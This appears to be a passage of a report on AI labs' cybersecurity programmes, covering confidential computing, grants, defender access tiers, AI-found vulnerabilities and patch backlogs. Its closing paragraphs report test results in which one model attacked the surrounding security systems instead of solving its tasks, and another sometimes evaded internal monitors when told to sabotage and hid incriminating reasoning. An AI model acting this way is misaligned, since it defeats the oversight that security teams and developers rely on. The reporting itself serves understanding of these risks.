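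The connection uses attested TLS. Muhammad Usama Sardar's team later found ways to exploit this technique to divert users' data to a compromised server. It is unclear whether Mithril's version has the same weakness.

The system protects users' data much better than it protects weights. Mithril Security's *Trust model* states that users don't have to trust the AI provider but do have to trust the cloud provider. Its *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* confirms that this includes the cloud provider's hardware and hypervisor. The system therefore suits a hospital that worries about an AI company's staff reading its prompts, but not an AI company that worries about a cloud technician copying its weights.

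The hypervisor can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, and it also runs the virtual TPM meant to attest to the machine's integrity. Mithril calls the protected environment an "enclave", but it is not a TEE in the sense of an environment that keeps out the cloud operator. The demonstration also used NVIDIA's A100, which predates the company's confidential GPUs. Mithril's instructions explain how to hash the weights, which reveals whether a model has been replaced but not whether it has been copied. They don't mention encrypting the weights.

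The lack of a remote login would give developers some protection, because an attacker with an engineer's password couldn't log in to the running server and copy the weights. But if the password also opened the developer's Azure account, the attacker could probably copy the disk where the weights were stored.

Mithril delivered most of the software Huynh had promised. The public code includes the custom operating system, a version of Kubernetes, the serving software and a client that checks attestation. It comes with instructions for running two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Anyone can download the weights of both, so the demonstration had no secret weights to protect.

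It is still a prototype, however, and Mithril Security's *Quick Tour* warns people not to test it with confidential information because some security features are missing. The security company Quarkslab had audited an earlier Mithril product and, according to Millet, found no vulnerabilities, but that product ran only on Intel processors. By April 2025, 12 people had bookmarked the new project on GitHub, which hosts its code, and the last change was made in March.

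Another Mithril Security project, AIGovTool, was closer to what OpenAI wanted for weights. Mithril developed it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. It lets a developer lease a model to a customer who runs it on the customer's own machines. Hardware protects the weights, limits how much the customer can use the model and provides an off-switch. In 2024 it was a proof of concept that worked only on processors with Intel's older SGX technology, which made it impractical for a large language model.

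### From hardware research to API credits

In March 2025 OpenAI said it had reviewed over 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects. It set five priorities for new grants: software patching, privacy of training data, detection of advanced attackers, integration of AI with security tools, and protection of AI agents. None of the five concerned trusted computing, isolated networks or data centres. OpenAI also introduced microgrants of API credit for trying out ideas quickly.

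By then, OpenAI had expanded its own use of AI for security, including agents that helped detect and respond to threats. Its models had also found vulnerabilities in open-source software. The company raised its top reward for outsiders who report serious flaws in its systems from $20,000 to $100,000.

OpenAI expanded the programme again on 5 February 2026, promising $10 million in API credits in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), ten times the original fund. It wanted teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components that other programs depend on, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which specialise in finding vulnerabilities.

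Very little of the money seems to have gone towards the hardware agenda. Mithril's is the only trusted computing grant OpenAI has described in any detail, although the 28 could include others. API credits are also poorly suited to hardware research. A researcher could use them to have a model search a chip's firmware for mistakes, but not to buy a server, build a tamper sensor or design a better memory controller.

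A million dollars would not have paid for a new accelerator, and NVIDIA had commercial reasons to develop confidential computing anyway. But small grants could have helped considerably in testing the protections. A single $10,000 grant would have covered the parts for both the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks several times over, though not the researchers' salaries.

OpenAI may have discouraged such work with its grant rules. In May 2024 it called for research on "how to circumvent the measures" and invited people working on the post's ideas to apply for grants. Yet the programme excluded offensive security from the start, and the *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* still does. OpenAI might well treat an attack on confidential computing as defensive if the researchers reported it to the manufacturer, since it gave credits to two companies that specialise in finding vulnerabilities. But an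 applicant planning to break an Intel processor could easily conclude from the form that applying was pointless.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

Grants help defenders pay for AI, but the model may still refuse their requests. A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from its owner or from someone who plans to attack it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automated monitors to look for suspicious activity, but these safeguards also obstruct legitimate security work.

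Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI announced together with the $10 million, is meant to solve this by putting fewer obstacles in front of people and companies that establish their identity and purpose. Researchers who need a more capable or permissive model can apply to an invitation-only programme. Members still may not steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without permission.

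The early participants included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike. When OpenAI wrote in 2024 that meaningful defence was out of reach for many, it did not mean organisations like these. Large banks were a sensible place to begin because their security teams can use a powerful model straight away, but giving them access did little to help organisations without such teams.

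OpenAI later applied the same approach on a larger scale through a programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and its Red tier gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by 3 September 2026, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It also promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, mainly for groups with small security budgets such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source projects.

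That is a thousand times the original grant fund, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months, after which a utility that depends on Daybreak may have to pay for it. The offer also includes training and technical help, which a utility without security specialists may need more than the credit.

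OpenAI has published more about how much defenders use its models than about what defenders achieve with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November 2026, puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks NATO stopped or how much sooner it noticed them.

Restricting the best models to trusted defenders works only while attackers have nothing comparable. OpenAI expected in February that other companies would soon release capable models, including some with public weights. *The Defender's Window*, a 2026 essay by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirms that several companies have since done so. OpenAI can refuse a customer, but nobody can withdraw a model an attacker has already downloaded. OpenAI now speaks of a "defender's window", a limited time for defenders to repair their systems before AI-assisted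 attacks become widespread.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders have been finding more flaws. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had already been publicly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. Security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Through its Glasswing project, Anthropic gave defenders access to its Mythos model. In an early report on the project, it wrote that a recent release from security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

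The flaws existed before anyone found them, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software is becoming more dangerous. Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. But because twice as many flaws were recorded, the number exploited also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026. The 2026 figure could still rise as attackers get to the newer flaws.

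Fixing flaws has proved much harder than finding them, which Anthropic acknowledged was a major challenge. When Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 issues and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that over 90% were real. The Next Web reported that they had confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, and that only 97 had been patched.

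That was only a couple of months into the project, and maintainers typically have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. But later figures were no better. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger after five months and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The true rate may be different, because VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Anthropic's data. VulnCheck did agree that AI is extremely useful for discovering vulnerabilities.

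OpenAI has a better record than Anthropic, though on a smaller set of projects. In its Patch the Planet programme, run with Trail of Bits, experts check what the models find and test patches before passing them to maintainers. By the start of November 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 1,885 issues in 65 projects. The programme had produced 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458. If each patch fixes one issue, the accepted patches fix about a quarter of the issues. The comparison with Anthropic is rough because the two companies count different things, but it suggests that a report with a tested patch is far more useful to a volunteer than a report alone.

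The share of flaws that defenders fix matters because an attacker may need only one of the rest. Suppose a company's software has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has an equal and independent chance of finding each one.

| Flaws that remain | Attacker finds each with a 5% chance | Attacker finds each with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% chance of finding at least one | Almost certain |
| 25 | 72% | Over 99% |
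| 5 | 23% | 67% |

Fixing three-quarters of the flaws helps against the weaker attacker but makes almost no difference against the stronger one. If AI improves both sides, defenders have to fix nearly every flaw to come out ahead. A company's prospects are better than the table suggests, because real flaws are not equally serious and the company can limit the damage after a break-in. Still, finding flaws faster is unlikely to make it safe on its own.

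AI can also help with defence in ways that don't involve software flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after criminals took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is close to the use OpenAI described in 2024, where a model finds something in a mass of data that people might have missed. Patching wouldn't have stopped every part of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which, according to Brockman, OpenAI's models combined unknown software flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet.

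### When the defender's model can attack

OpenAI's Astra model shows how closely the skills of attackers and defenders overlap. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the definition, and it released the model two days later. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

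Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests with human experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file.

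These results make the backlog of patches more worrying. A patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. Turning that information into a working attack used to require a skilled person. A model that can do it reliably leaves users less time to install the update. Defenders can use the same ability to test which flaws are dangerous and fix the worst first.

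OpenAI tries to give defenders these skills while denying them to attackers. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into prohibited cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate users. In November, OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model specialised for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, which it offers to defenders through Daybreak.

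None of these restrictions would bind someone who stole Astra's weights. As OpenAI's models get better at cyber defence, they also become more useful to a hostile government, which gives it another reason to steal them. Success with the fifth measure therefore makes the other five more important.

Defenders also have to consider what happens if their own model misbehaves. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A model that reads a company's logs and repairs its servers has much the same access as a trusted employee, so it could do as much harm as a malicious employee.

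In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, whereas Astra never did. But Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Its written reasoning also revealed less incriminating information than Sol's. A security team that relies on such a model needs to limit the model's access and keep logs it can't alter, much as it would for a human administrator.
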